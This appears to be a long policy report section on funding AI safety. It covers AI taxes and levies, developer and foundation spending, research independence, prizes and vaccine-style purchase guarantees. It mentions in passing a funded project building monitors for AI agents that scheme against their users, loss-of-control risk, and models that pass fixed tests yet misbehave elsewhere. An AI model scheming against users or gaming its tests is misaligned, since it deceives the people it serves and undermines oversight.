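Politicians have focused on taxing data centres. In 2026 Virginia introduced the first American tax on their electricity use but kept its sales tax exemption for their equipment, according to TaxProf Blog's *Virginia Rewrites the Tax Bargain for AI Data Centers* (2026). Senator Ron Wyden has proposed taxing data centre operators' gross receipts at a low single-digit rate to support workers and communities (Senate Finance Committee, 2026). His committee asked the public how to spend the money, so the plan had room for other uses, but Thomson Reuters'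 *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* reports that he wanted priority for people whom AI harms economically.

Senator Bernie Sanders proposed an equity levy in June 2026. Companies with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI would issue enough new shares to give the government half of their stock. Under his *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, the levy's base would include AI data centres, the chips and computers inside them, advanced robotics, and models trained with at least 10²⁵ calculations. His office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the government could draw 5% of the fund a year, or $350 billion, enough to send every American more than $1,000.

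The bill lists payments to the public, health care, education, housing and a healthy environment as uses for the money. It addresses safety through the government's votes as a shareholder, which the commission managing the shares would have to use to promote "public safety," workers' welfare and competition. All the national AI safety institutes together spend less than a thousandth of the proposed annual draw.

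Only the last type of proposal would give money to safety research. Mirit Eyal and Yonathan Arbel, law professors at the University of Alabama, suggest tax credits for companies that do this research and for customers who buy safe AI products. Companies that broke safety rules would pay rising penalties, which would fund public research, according to TaxProf Blog's *Eyal & Arbel*.

The credits could be expensive. Anthropic probably spends $1.2 billion to $1.8 billion a year on computing for safety work, so a 20% credit for that company alone would cost the government $240 million to $360 million a year. Much of this would reward work that Anthropic already does. Some developers might get little from a credit at first, because OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI make no profit and so pay no federal corporate income tax, according to Ramzanali. The penalties have the same weakness as in the twenty-company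 example, because researchers would lose their funding whenever companies obeyed the rules. Money from penalties would therefore suit one-off spending, such as equipment or prizes, better than salaries.

### A levy of 0.1%

A levy to pay for safety could be far smaller than any of these taxes. The Wall Street Journal reported OpenAI's annualised revenue as about $50 billion in late November 2026. A 0.1% levy on that revenue would raise about $50 million a year.

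That $50 million is about three-fifths of the £60 million (roughly $80 million) that Britain planned to spend annually on its AI Security Institute, and five times the budget of a typical smaller institute. It would pay for a $20 million incident-reporting desk two and a half times over. Matching the $200 million that all the national institutes together spend would take 0.4% of OpenAI's revenue, or less if other developers also paid. A $500 million joint safety laboratory would take 1%. The Casar bill's 3% rate, applied to $50 billion, would come to $1.5 billion.

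A customer with a $20 monthly subscription would pay two cents more a month if OpenAI passed on the whole 0.1% levy. This would hardly discourage anyone from using AI, so the levy would raise steady revenue but would not make the company more careful, which would require rules on testing and security.

The European Union already charges large online platforms and search engines a similar fee, which pays for their supervision under the Digital Services Act. The European Commission divides these costs among the companies according to their number of users, up to 0.05% of each company's worldwide profit. The fees totalled about €45 million in the first year. In September 2025, Meta and TikTok won a ruling from an EU court that the Commission had used the wrong legal procedure to set the method for calculating the fee, but the court left the fee in force while the Commission corrected this.

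An AI levy could copy the first part of this arrangement, setting the budget before calculating what developers owe. It shouldn't copy the profit-based limit, because even a large developer would pay nothing if it made a loss.

### Objections

Critics of AI taxes mostly have much higher rates in mind. *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, from ITIF, a Washington think tank that favours technology, argues that a compute tax would slow the spread of AI and push investment towards places such as Brazil, Mexico and the United Arab Emirates. It also argues that AI is unlikely to cause mass unemployment or shrink the tax base. If so, that weakens the case for a tax to replace lost wages, but not for a levy to pay for safety.

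The threat of relocation depends on what the levy taxes. A developer can avoid a tax on computing power by building its next data centre in another country, but it can't avoid a tax on use by moving its customers. Irwin and colleagues want governments to tax tokens where people use them, partly for this reason and partly because countries without AI companies would then get some of the revenue. The French ticket levy works the same way, since every airline that flies out of Paris pays it, whatever its nationality. A company could still refuse to serve a country that taxed it, but few would give up a national market to save 0.1% of what they earned there.

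Passing costs on to users is a bigger problem with the token tax than with a small levy. Gordon and Patel warn that a token tax falls on productive and wasteful uses alike and can spread through the economy, because businesses use AI to make other things. A business might pay the tax on the AI that writes its software, and its customers might pay it again on the AI inside that software. Irwin and colleagues would exempt sales between businesses, which is sensible for a 10% tax but would remove a large part of the tax base. At 0.1%, three layers of tax add about 0.3% to the price, so a government could include sales between businesses and keep the rules simple. Whether users or developers should bear the cost is partly a question of fairness.

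Defining the tax base would cause more trouble. An airline passenger is easy to define, but AI is often one feature of a larger product. If a software company charges $30 a month for an office package that includes an AI assistant, it has an incentive to claim that the assistant accounts for only $1. Taxing tokens would avoid this problem, but models divide text up differently, and the same sentence takes more tokens in some languages than in others. With a simple token charge, speakers of some languages could therefore pay more tax for the same text.

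The Sanders bill shows how hard it is to decide which companies an AI tax should cover. Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) objects that the bill would apply to Nvidia, Tesla and Dell as well as the AI laboratories, and that a 50% tax would reduce the valuations behind the $7 trillion estimate. The first objection is partly unfair, since the bill would require companies to separate their AI business from their other businesses and would tax only the AI part. But separating them within the required 90 days would be a huge undertaking.

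At a rate of 0.1%, mistakes in defining the tax base would have small effects. A government could begin with the few companies that sell access to the most powerful models. For packages that combine AI with other products, it could treat a fixed percentage of the price as AI. If that were 20% for the $30 office package, the levy would be less than a cent a month. The government could exempt people who run open-weight models on their own machines and collect from cloud companies that host the models for paying customers.

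### Keeping the watchdog independent

Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the government can't be a neutral regulator of companies it partly owns (Leddy, *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*). A government that relied on AI shares to send every citizen $1,000 a year would find it painful to delay a profitable model.

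A levy could create a weaker version of the same conflict. If a monitoring body received 0.1% of the industry's revenue, its budget would double when that revenue doubled. If it persuaded governments to halt a dangerous product and industry sales fell by half, its budget would drop from $50 million to $25 million just when it had the most to do.

Setting the budget first mostly solves this. The body's members would agree that it needs $50 million and divide the bill among the developers in proportion to their revenue. If total revenue fell from $50 billion to $25 billion, the rate would rise from 0.1% to 0.2% to raise the same amount. Developers would find it no easier to withhold the levy than their other taxes. They could still lobby for a smaller budget, so governments or an independent board would have to set it without giving developers a vote.

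Setting the budget first also removes the temptation for finance ministers to divert the money. They generally dislike earmarking, with some reason, because a tax rarely raises the amount its purpose needs, and earmarked money can't go to something more urgent. France took over its ticket levy in the same year that it sharply raised the rates. A levy that collects only $50 million leaves no surplus to take. If companies pay the monitoring body directly, as other companies pay the oil pollution funds, a parliament would have to change the levy law to get the money.

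Still, the French levy sent money abroad for almost twenty years, through several changes of government and a financial crisis. Few voluntary contributions last that long. An earmark makes it more awkward to take the money away, but doesn't prevent it.

### American opposition and what others could do

Many of the largest AI developers are American, so the US government would probably regard a foreign levy on AI as a tax on American companies. In June 2025, President Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over a similar tax, its digital services tax on the local revenue of large online companies, so Canada dropped the tax the day before the first payments were due. Irwin and colleagues list a veto by AI superpowers among the main objections to a token tax.

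American pressure doesn't always work. Britain kept its digital services tax, at 2% of revenue from British users, when it made a trade deal with the United States in May 2025. The tax raises about £800 million a year, so the British government had a strong reason to keep it. A levy of 0.1% would raise far less, and a finance ministry might not think it was worth a tariff dispute. But the levy would also cost American companies less, and a charge that funds testing may be easier to justify than one that only raises revenue.

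The United States may tax AI itself. In June, Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described the Sanders bill as unlikely to become law with Republicans in control of Congress. But in November voters supported limits on data centres in 52 of 53 local ballot measures, and Wyden will chair the Senate Finance Committee from 2027, according to Akin's *Why New Data Center Taxes May Be Closer Than You Think* (2026). Akin, a law firm, thinks Congress is more likely to remove data centres' tax breaks than to pass Wyden's proposed tax. One proposal to remove the tax breaks would raise $29.9 billion over ten years, and some Republicans have introduced similar bills.

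Congress would decide how to spend the revenue from an American tax of this sort. A small part could support the American testing institute and pay the country's dues to an international desk. Because no foreign body would be taxing American companies, the tax would avoid the objection that stopped the shipping charge.

Other countries don't need to wait for a treaty. Sagasti suggests starting with a coalition of like-minded countries when a worldwide tax is out of reach. Each government could pass its own levy, with the same base and rate as the others, and agree to give a fixed share of the money to a common programme. Suppose the EU, Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea did this, and that their users provided 30% of OpenAI's revenue. At 0.1%, the levy would raise $15 million a year from OpenAI, three-quarters of the cost of the incident desk. Levies on other developers would probably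 cover the rest.

A coalition without the United States and China could fund an open testing tool or an incident desk, although both countries would benefit without paying. It couldn't send inspectors into American or Chinese data centres, though, unless they had a right to enter.

The levy would also have to add to what governments already spend, but a finance ministry might cut its institute's budget by the amount the levy raised. The countries could guard against this by spending the money on a programme that has no existing budget, which is another reason to start with the incident desk. They could keep the rate low enough that no company would leave over it and no finance minister would miss the money, and let the United States join later through its own tax.

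## Can companies, philanthropists and purchase guarantees pay for it?

Private money can be raised without a treaty or a new tax. AI companies already spend far more on safety than governments do, and the fortunes they have created could soon pay for much more. But the companies' safety spending goes mostly to their own products, and most of the new philanthropic wealth consists of shares in the companies that independent researchers would need to check.

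### What developers pay for themselves

A business won't let an AI agent handle its invoices if the agent sometimes makes them up, so developers pay for a good deal of reliability and security work to make their products sellable. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) notes that some suppliers have even offered to cover customers' legal losses without limit to keep sales up. The paper argues that insurers, auditors, large customers and investors can all reward careful developers, much as rising insurance premiums led owners of commercial property to install new roofs. AI is harder to insure than property because many products depend on the same few models, and one fault could bring claims from thousands of customers at once.

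Reputation matters too, since a scandal can drive away customers and staff and lead to regulation. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), 12 companies published or updated plans in 2025 for managing the risks of their most powerful models. Most such risk management is still voluntary.

Legal liability is a weaker incentive when the possible harm exceeds what a company could pay. Suppose a company worth $10 billion could remove a 1% chance of an accident costing $100 billion. Removing that risk is worth $1 billion to society but only $100 million to the company, because a court can't take more than the company has. If the fix costs $300 million, the company has no financial reason to pay for it.

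Developers also have little reason to pay for work that mainly helps others. A company may write a test for its own models, but keeping a public version up to date mostly saves its rivals money. It gains even less from publishing failures. If five companies each spend $2 million on the same training method and it doesn't work, the first to find out could have saved the others $8 million by publishing the result, but it would have earned nothing for helping its competitors.

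Companies have a more mixed record on tests that might embarrass them. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their own tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. But the developers chose the tests and decided how much to publish.

### Grants to outside researchers

The AI Safety Fund is the developers' main joint effort to pay for research outside their own laboratories. It began in October 2023 with more than $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropic donors, according to *AI Safety Fund* by the Frontier Model Forum, the four companies' industry association. In the second of its two grant rounds so far, 11 teams chosen from over 100 proposals received more than $5 million, according to the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. One team is building monitors to catch AI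 agents that scheme against their users, and another is testing how well agents can hack.

Anthropic alone probably spends as much on safety computing in about two or three days as the whole AI Safety Fund is worth. At first, the fund would pay only for research on models that companies had already deployed, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*, so it couldn't support outside tests before a release, when they can do the most good.

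OpenAI also makes its own grants, besides contributing to Britain's Alignment Project. In August 2026 it offered $1 million, plus up to $1 million in credits for its models, to 14 projects on economic opportunity and social resilience, some of them about AI safety. More than 400 people and organisations had applied, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI partners with Yonsei University for advanced AI research* (2026). The cash averages about $70,000 per project for six months' work.

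### The new foundations

The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, is now the largest charity in the United States by assets. At the end of 2025 it held OpenAI shares worth $140.2 billion and rights to another $26.8 billion, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which quotes a New York Times report on the foundation's tax filing. In October 2025 it pledged $25 billion for health and "AI resilience" but set no time frame, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). In March 2026 its chair, Bret Taylor, wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that the foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year.

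Until recently the OpenAI Foundation paid out very little. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation's $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) puts its 2024 grants at $7.6 million, including $1 million for the AI Safety Fund. In 2025 it granted about $41 million, nearly all to community organisations. In the eight months to December 2026 it approved $1 billion in grants and paid out several hundred million, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026).

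It is unclear how much of this is for AI safety. More than $125 million will pay for health and biology data (Mahajan and Trefethen, *Public Data for Health*, 2026), and $50 million will go to 163 community groups (OpenAI Foundation, *Supporting Communities*, 2026). The resilience programme covers model safety, biosecurity and the protection of children, and the foundation doesn't seem to have published a separate budget for model safety. If model safety received 5% of the $1 billion, that would be $50 million, about a quarter of what all the national institutes spend in a year.

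American law requires private foundations to pay out roughly 5% of their assets each year. For the OpenAI Foundation that would be over $8 billion, but the rule doesn't apply because it doesn't count as a private foundation. Its $1 billion is 0.6% of its assets. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the 130 billion OpenAI Foundation has other nonprofits on edge* points out that the foundation would also have trouble spending much more quickly, since its wealth is mostly a stake in one company and not cash.

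According to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, Anthropic's seven founders have made an even larger promise, to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the price of the company's stock market launch in November 2026. The company also plans to put 5% of its shares into a new Public Benefit Fund, the article says. The founders' pledge is voluntary and revocable, as Canelakes (2026) reports in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, and its value depends on the share price. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. The causes under discussion range from global health to animal welfare, but if 1% of the founders' pledge went to AI safety, it would still fund all the national institutes for more than five years.

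For now, AI safety depends on a few established donors. The largest is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which gets most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. In 2025 it offered about $40 million for technical safety research in a single call for proposals. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly distributes money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, gave away about $34 million that year, largely for AI safety. The Hewlett Foundation (2026), one of the few large newcomers whose money doesn't come from AI, announced $100 million over five years for the security risks of AI, biotechnology and quantum computing. One of its grants will give a University of Virginia team $3.4 million to study a question developers tend to neglect, whether models' scores on biology tests match what people can do in a laboratory, according to the UVA School of Data Science's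 *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks* (2026).

### Should customers or capability research give up computing power?

Developers could contribute far more than these grants by moving their own computing power into safety research. Gan's model, published in November 2026, compares taking that power from customers and from capability research by how much each reduces risk for every unit of service that customers lose. It starts from the split given earlier, with 45% of compute for customers and 5% for safety, and makes these further assumptions:

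- One company moves from AI that can automate coding to AI that outperforms top experts in 18 months, and its computing power doubles every six months.
- The danger is losing control of the AI. Some of it builds up with every month at a given level of ability, and some comes with each step up.
- More safety compute brings diminishing returns. Nearly tripling safety's share, from 5% to 14.8%, makes learning only about 36% faster.
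- A regulator lets customers lose up to 11.5% of the services they would have had over the 18 months, and no milestone may slip by more than a year.
- The danger ends when the company reaches the final level.

Taking a unit of compute from capability research cuts risk by 25% more than taking it from customers, because slowing capability research gives safety researchers more time. But the slowdown also makes customers wait longer for the compute that capability research frees when it finishes, so the comparison depends on how much of that compute customers could use.

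| Freed compute that customers can use | Risk cut per unit of lost service, if customers pay | Risk cut per unit of lost service, if capability research pays |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 0.084 | 0.062 |
| None of it | 0.084 | 0.111 |

A total risk of 1.39 in this table corresponds to a 75% chance of catastrophe. Customers and capability research are equally good sources when customers would end up with 63.5% of all compute. Customers should pay if their share would be higher, and capability research should contribute as well if it would be lower.

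The answer also depends on how much lost service the regulator allows, because each further unit of compute taken from customers hurts them more than the last. If the regulator allowed three times as much, taking compute from capability research would cause a smaller loss, whatever customers could use later. The same is true when a company already devotes more than about 64% of its compute to research, because a cut then causes less delay. Gan thinks one leading developer exceeds that share, based on its 2026 accounts.

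The model depends heavily on assumed risks, and it includes rivals only through the one-year limit on delay. It also depends on the regulator, because a company deciding alone would have the competitive reasons described earlier to move much less compute.

### Independence

A foundation whose wealth is in AI shares has a financial interest in the findings it pays for. If a safety study led to rules that cut OpenAI's value by 10%, the OpenAI Foundation would lose about $17 billion, many times what it plans to give away in a year. The older donors have ties to the industry too. Tallinn, Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt, who funds Schmidt Sciences, all invested in Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. They may have invested because they cared about safety, but a critic of Anthropic would find it hard to raise money without asking one of its early backers.

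Depending on a few wealthy donors is also risky for researchers. The FTX Future Fund, financed by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, had promised roughly $160 million in grants by autumn 2022, many of them for AI safety and pandemic prevention. Bankman-Fried's exchange collapsed that November, and the fund's staff resigned. Some grantees never got their money, and others worried they would have to return what they had received.

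Some researchers depend on companies for access more than for money. A team studying a closed model needs an account, and sometimes early or deeper access, and the company can refuse or withdraw either. In 2024 more than 100 researchers signed an open letter asking developers to promise not to suspend or sue people who test their models in good faith.

Medicine provides the best evidence on how much industry funding affects results. In 2017 Andreas Lundh and colleagues reviewed 75 papers that compared drug and medical device studies with and without industry sponsors. Industry-sponsored studies were 27% more likely to report that the product worked, so if 50 of every 100 independent studies reported this, about 64 of every 100 sponsored ones would. They were also 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. The sponsored studies were generally no less careful, but sponsors can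 compare a drug with a weak alternative or leave disappointing trials unpublished. Companies may also fund trials mainly of drugs that are likely to work, which would explain part of the gap without any bias.

Negative results do go unpublished. Erick Turner and colleagues compared 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US drug regulator with what journals had published by 2008. The regulator considered 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the other 36, 22 were not published and 11 were published in a way that made them look positive. A doctor reading the journals would have thought that 94% of the trials had succeeded, when the true figure was 51%. The comparison was possible because companies had to register their trials before running them. AI safety experiments have no comparable requirement.

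Much of the research might not happen without industry money, so refusing that money would not necessarily make the research more independent. According to Business Today, OpenAI defended its grant to the Alignment Project partly by arguing that outside teams can pursue work that would matter even if today's methods stop working. Few governments were paying for that work on a similar scale.

The Health Effects Institute shows how to accept industry money while keeping research independent. Since 1980 the US Environmental Protection Agency and vehicle manufacturers have split its core costs roughly equally, and neither chooses the studies. In the 1990s industry disputed Harvard research linking fine particles in the air to early deaths. The institute had a separate team reanalyse the data, and in 2000 the team confirmed the main findings, even though they were unfavourable to the manufacturers.

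Audits need similar protection. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues ran an experiment with 473 factories, some of which were randomly assigned auditors. Those auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool and were subject to spot checks. They were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories cut their pollution. AI developers could likewise pay into a pool, and an independent body could assign testers to their models.

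The Meridian Institute, an independent non-profit, ran the AI Safety Fund until announcing its own closure in June 2025, and the companies' association then took over. In November 2026, OpenAI attached better terms to a $2 million commitment for research on children and AI. The researchers keep control of their conclusions and publish negative or inconclusive findings, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety* (2026).

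### Prizes

Unlike a grant, which pays for work, a prize pays only for success. The funder doesn't need to know who is most likely to succeed, and loses little if nobody does. But competitors have to finance their own attempts, which favours rich teams.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, reduced that problem in its AI Cyber Challenge, a competition from 2023 to 2025 to build systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. It gave seven small companies $1 million each to enter and seven semi-finalists $2 million each, then awarded $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million to the top three. The organisers planted 70 flaws for the final, and the teams' systems found 54 and repaired 43. The finalists released their systems as open source, so the prize money paid for a public good.

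The judges could score the contest easily because they had planted the flaws themselves. Judging was much harder for the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, which offered prizes in 2022 for ways to get an AI system to report what it knows. It received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000 in awards of up to $20,000. Nobody solved the problem, and its judges were rewarding promising ideas, as a grant committee does.

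### The pneumococcal vaccine commitment

An advance market commitment is a promise to buy a product at a set price when the product doesn't exist yet or nobody makes enough of it. Without that promise, buyers can wait until a company has spent $500 million on a vaccine for poor countries, then bargain the price down to little more than the cost of making each dose. A company that expects this won't develop the vaccine.

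Pneumococcus is a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis, and in 2000 it was killing hundreds of thousands of young children a year. A vaccine existed in rich countries, but it cost more than $50 a dose and missed some of the strains common in Africa and Asia. In 2009 Italy, Britain, Canada, Russia, Norway and the Gates Foundation put $1.5 billion behind a commitment to change this. It worked in these steps:

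1. Experts wrote a specification. The vaccine had to cover at least 60% of severe cases in the region where it would be used, and it had to include three named strains. An independent committee decided which vaccines qualified.
2. Gavi estimated that poor countries would need 200 million doses a year.
3. A company that promised to supply part of this for ten years earned the same share of the $1.5 billion. GSK and Pfizer each promised 30 million doses a year, or 15%, which was worth $225 million.
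4. Donors paid that money as a top-up of $3.50 on each early dose, which raised the price to $7. The $225 million covered about 64 million doses, just over two years' supply.
5. After that, the company had to sell its remaining doses for no more than $3.50.

Each company would receive an average of about $4.25 a dose over the ten years. Donors paid the top-up only on doses that countries had ordered, and the countries contributed a little themselves, so a company whose vaccine no country ordered would have received nothing.

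In 2020 the economists Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder estimated that the vaccines had reached more than 150 million children and saved about 700,000 lives. They also found that the vaccine spread through poor countries years faster than the rotavirus vaccine, which had no such commitment. But GSK's and Pfizer's vaccines were almost finished when the scheme began, so it mostly paid for factories and faster delivery. It is much weaker evidence on whether a purchase guarantee can lead to an invention. Médecins Sans Frontières, the medical charity, complained that too much of the money went to two companies already earning billions from the vaccine in rich countries. A cheaper producer, the Serum Institute of India, joined only in 2020, at about $2 a dose.

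### Which AI outputs could a funder specify in advance?

A verification device is probably the best candidate for a purchase guarantee. Inspectors may one day need hardware that shows whether a data centre is training a large model without revealing the model. A funder could specify an error rate, a maximum price and a period during which the device must withstand tampering by hired experts.

Suppose development would cost a company $30 million and had a 50% chance of success, and each device would cost $200 to make. If governments promised to buy 100,000 devices at $800 each, a successful company would make $60 million above its production costs, just enough to justify the risk. Governments would pay the $80 million only if the device worked.

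The obstacle is demand, because no agreement yet requires anyone to install such a device. A purchase guarantee might therefore pay for devices that nobody uses. Until there is an agreement, a prize for a working, published design would make more sense, and the design might make an agreement easier to reach.

Finding software flaws also suits payment by results, as the DARPA contest showed. So does proving a precisely stated theorem about an AI system, because a computer can check the proof. Payment by results only partly suits tests of companies' models. A funder can safely pay testers for each serious flaw they find, but paying for each clean result would encourage them not to look hard. An incident desk needs a yearly budget because its work requires no invention.

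Purchase guarantees suit open-ended alignment research least. A vaccine contract can require a product that "covers 60% of severe cases", but nobody can write an equivalent requirement for a model that reliably does what people intend. A capable model might pass any fixed test and still misbehave elsewhere. A funder could instead give prizes years later for the results that turned out to matter, including useful failures, but researchers would still need grants to live on in the meantime.

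## How does one choose between the financing channels?

Prizes suit some AI safety outputs and yearly budgets suit others, so a funder has to look at the output before deciding where the money should come from. In a 2001 study for the Swedish Ministry for Foreign Affairs, Francisco Sagasti and Keith Bezanson set out a decision tree for making this choice and tried it on biodiversity, climate change, AIDS research, conflict prevention and financial stability. With a few additions, it works reasonably well for AI too.

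### The 2001 decision tree

1. Can governments make the people who benefit from the good, or who cause the harm, pay for it? Economists call this internalising the externality. If governments largely can, the money should come from a market, from taxes and fees, or from both.
2. If they can't, or only to a limited extent, should the money be private or public?
3. If private, should it come from corporations or from individuals?
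4. If from corporations, should they be profit-making or non-profit? Foundations, charities and universities count as non-profit corporations here.
5. If public, should it come from national governments or international institutions?
6. If from national governments, should they be those of richer or developing countries?
7. If from international institutions, should they be development banks, or other bodies such as the UN and regional organisations?

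One way to internalise an externality is to create a market. The United States did this for sulphur dioxide, which causes acid rain. The government limits total emissions, divides the total into permits and lets companies trade them, so a factory that can cut its emissions cheaply sells its spare permits to one that can't. Purchase guarantees also create a market where there were no buyers. National tax offices can collect international taxes and agree on how to share the proceeds, so a world tax office isn't necessary. Even a working market needs some public money, for example to pay its regulators.

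If members pay dues according to how much they use or benefit from the good, the dues are a fee and belong under the first question. UN dues are based on national income, so they are public money.

Private financing includes gifts, lottery tickets, foundation grants and companies' changes to their own practices, such as those BP and Shell made to cut emissions. Sagasti and Bezanson considered private sources modest compared with the other channels, but in AI safety, developers outspend the national institutes.

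On the public side, governments can use aid budgets, other ministries' budgets or tax breaks. Development banks mostly lend, which suits the complementary activities each country carries out at home, but a country has little reason to borrow for work that mainly benefits its neighbours. Sagasti and Bezanson therefore wanted richer countries to pay for most of the core of a global public good, and developing countries and the banks to pay for most of the rest.

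Few goods follow a single path through the tree. Funders can combine branches at every question, and Sagasti and Bezanson call the result the good's "financing fingerprint". Gavi, the vaccine fund, combines government pledges, foundation grants, bonds and payments from the countries that receive the vaccines. Club de Madrid compares eight funds, including Gavi, and concludes that successful ones almost always combine public money, an international institution and private capital. But most of the eight are large and long-lived, and a fair test of this conclusion would also include mixed funds that failed.

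Mixing government and foundation money in one fund has drawbacks. In Gavi's early days, some governments hesitated to give it large sums until it settled how it would choose its board and account for the money. Governments must follow stricter accounting rules than foundations, so a mixed fund tends to end up with the strictest partner's paperwork. Each partner may also try to pay only for the programmes and leave the overheads to the others.

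### Seven criteria for comparing mechanisms

The tree usually leaves several mechanisms in play. To compare them, Sagasti and Bezanson use seven criteria:

- Scope: how many kinds of public good the mechanism can pay for, from narrow to broad.
- Amount: how much it can raise, from limited to very large, and whether that is enough.
- Sustainability: whether the money is sporadic, or predictable over the long term.
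- Fairness: whether those who benefit equally pay equally, and whether those with more capacity pay more.
- Flexibility: how easily people can change the way it works.
- Administrative complexity: the legal, accounting and coordination burden.
- Political feasibility: whether the groups that matter would support it within a reasonable time.

They rated a range of mechanisms on all seven. The ratings are their own judgements from experience, and they say plainly that these are not based on empirical research. They hoped the exercise would move discussion away from moral appeals and towards practical questions of money.

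The exercise can also show that a good needs little new money. Their example is weather forecasting, which relied in 2001 on about 10,000 land stations, most of them in North America, Europe and parts of Asia. Large parts of Africa had none, so a new station there would have improved global forecasts far more than another in western Europe. An AI institute with a fixed budget faces a similar choice when it decides whether to test a popular model again or a neglected one for the first time.

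### Other starting points

Todd Sandler's *On financing global and international public goods* (2001), a World Bank working paper, begins with three properties of the good: whether it is rival, whether anyone can exclude non-payers, and its aggregation technology, meaning how contributions combine. Anand's *Financing the Provision of Global Public Goods* (2002) makes the related argument that funders should develop sources of money with the technology for producing each good in mind. The Swedish tree has no question about how contributions combine.

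More recent work tends to score funding sources without looking closely at the good being funded. *Financing the Global Commons to Achieve the Sustainable Development Goals* (Næss-Schmidt, Thöne and colleagues, 2024) uses six criteria: whether a source is easy to calculate and collect, whether it is easy to explain, whether its revenue is stable and sufficient, what harm it does to the economy, how it affects rich and poor countries, and whether it is naturally international, so that governments would struggle to tax it alone.

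An incident-reporting network shows how these approaches can disagree. The first question in the Swedish decision tree leads to a user fee, because members can pay for the alerts they receive. Under Sandler's three properties, poor countries should join for almost nothing, because a fee could keep some countries out and early warning is a weakest-link good. Under Næss-Schmidt and colleagues' criteria, a contribution based on national income would be the best choice, and an equally good one for a vaccine. This contribution happens to solve the problem that Sandler's approach reveals, because it charges poor countries very little.

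The approaches also differ in how they treat political feasibility. Næss-Schmidt and colleagues gave their best scores to income-based contributions and to carbon taxes on industries that compete globally, such as shipping, aviation and steel. They calculated that a tax of $100 a tonne could raise over $500 billion in 2030. They wanted sources that would work without every country's support, but political feasibility was not one of their six criteria. Governments have since failed twice to adopt a much smaller charge on shipping. This supports Sagasti and Bezanson's 2001 warning that international taxes might be no more feasible than in 1980, when a commission led by former German chancellor Willy Brandt proposed them.

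Income-based contributions have a mixed record too. The UN agreed in 1970 that rich countries should give 0.7% of national income in aid, but in 2023 the main donors gave 0.37%. Næss-Schmidt and colleagues blame the shortfall on a lack of enforcement. Their main evidence that the idea can work is the European Union, which has a legal right to draw such contributions from its members' budgets.

Others rate the institutions that would spend the money. In a 2006 volume for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods, the former World Bank official Alexander Shakow rated the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) "quite effective", and the World Health Organization and the World Trade Organization only moderately effective. The two highest-rated institutions have their own sources of income, since the IMF holds capital subscribed by its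 members and WIPO charges for its services. That fits the case for steady funding, but a handful of institutions is too few to show that funding explains the difference in effectiveness.

Club de Madrid wants finance that attracts other money and is coordinated, predictable, systematic and fair. It does not use scores, arguing that no single formula could find the best mix because public goods compete with each other. This approach is sensible but gives a finance ministry little help in choosing between two proposals.

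### Alignment research in the tree

Sagasti and Bezanson's case study of AIDS vaccine research is a good model for published alignment research, because both have uncertain results and companies do much of the related work for profit. The case study also shows how hard it can be to define the public good. Some people counted only published knowledge, while others included the vaccines or the capacity to do research. A patented discovery was a delayed public good, free for all to use once the patent ran out. Alignment methods likewise range from those that are published, to those a company releases after its next product launch, to those it never releases.

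People proposed tax credits and a guaranteed market to encourage companies to develop AIDS vaccines. The International AIDS Vaccine Initiative, a partnership of public and private funders, reported that existing American tax breaks had done little. It wanted a credit on all of a company's vaccine research, although a credit only on increases in research would waste less money on work already under way. One argument was that a guaranteed market of $250 million would persuade companies to invest, but that now looks far too low, since donors later committed six times as much to a pneumococcal vaccine that was nearly finished. Companies said the main obstacle was scientific uncertainty, which suggests they wanted help with research costs more than a promise of sales.

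A market suits alignment research even less. The inventor of a safety method could patent it and charge for licences, but every developer that refused to pay would run a less safe model. A levy on developers avoids this, because they pay whether or not they use a given method. The answer to the first question is therefore "partly, through a levy", and until a levy exists the money has to come from elsewhere.

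Public and charitable money should go to the parts of alignment research that developers neglect, namely theory and reports of failures. AIDS research was divided in a similar way. Governments and charities paid for most of the basic science, while drug companies paid for almost all the work on treatments, which they could sell.

Within the private branch, the tree leads to foundations, because companies already spend heavily on their own research and few individuals can judge a proposal. Guterres has argued that the future of AI cannot be "left to the whims of a few billionaires", according to UN News' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (2026). That is a strong argument against private control of AI, but a weaker one against private grants for research that everyone can read.

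On the public side, the money will probably come mainly from national governments. International organisations funded little AIDS research, and the UN's AIDS programme coordinated the work but did not fund it. No international body seems to be a major funder of alignment research either. Developing countries could still do part of the work. According to the AIDS study, a country needs its own researchers to make use of knowledge from abroad, and lower salaries let funders buy more research for the same money.

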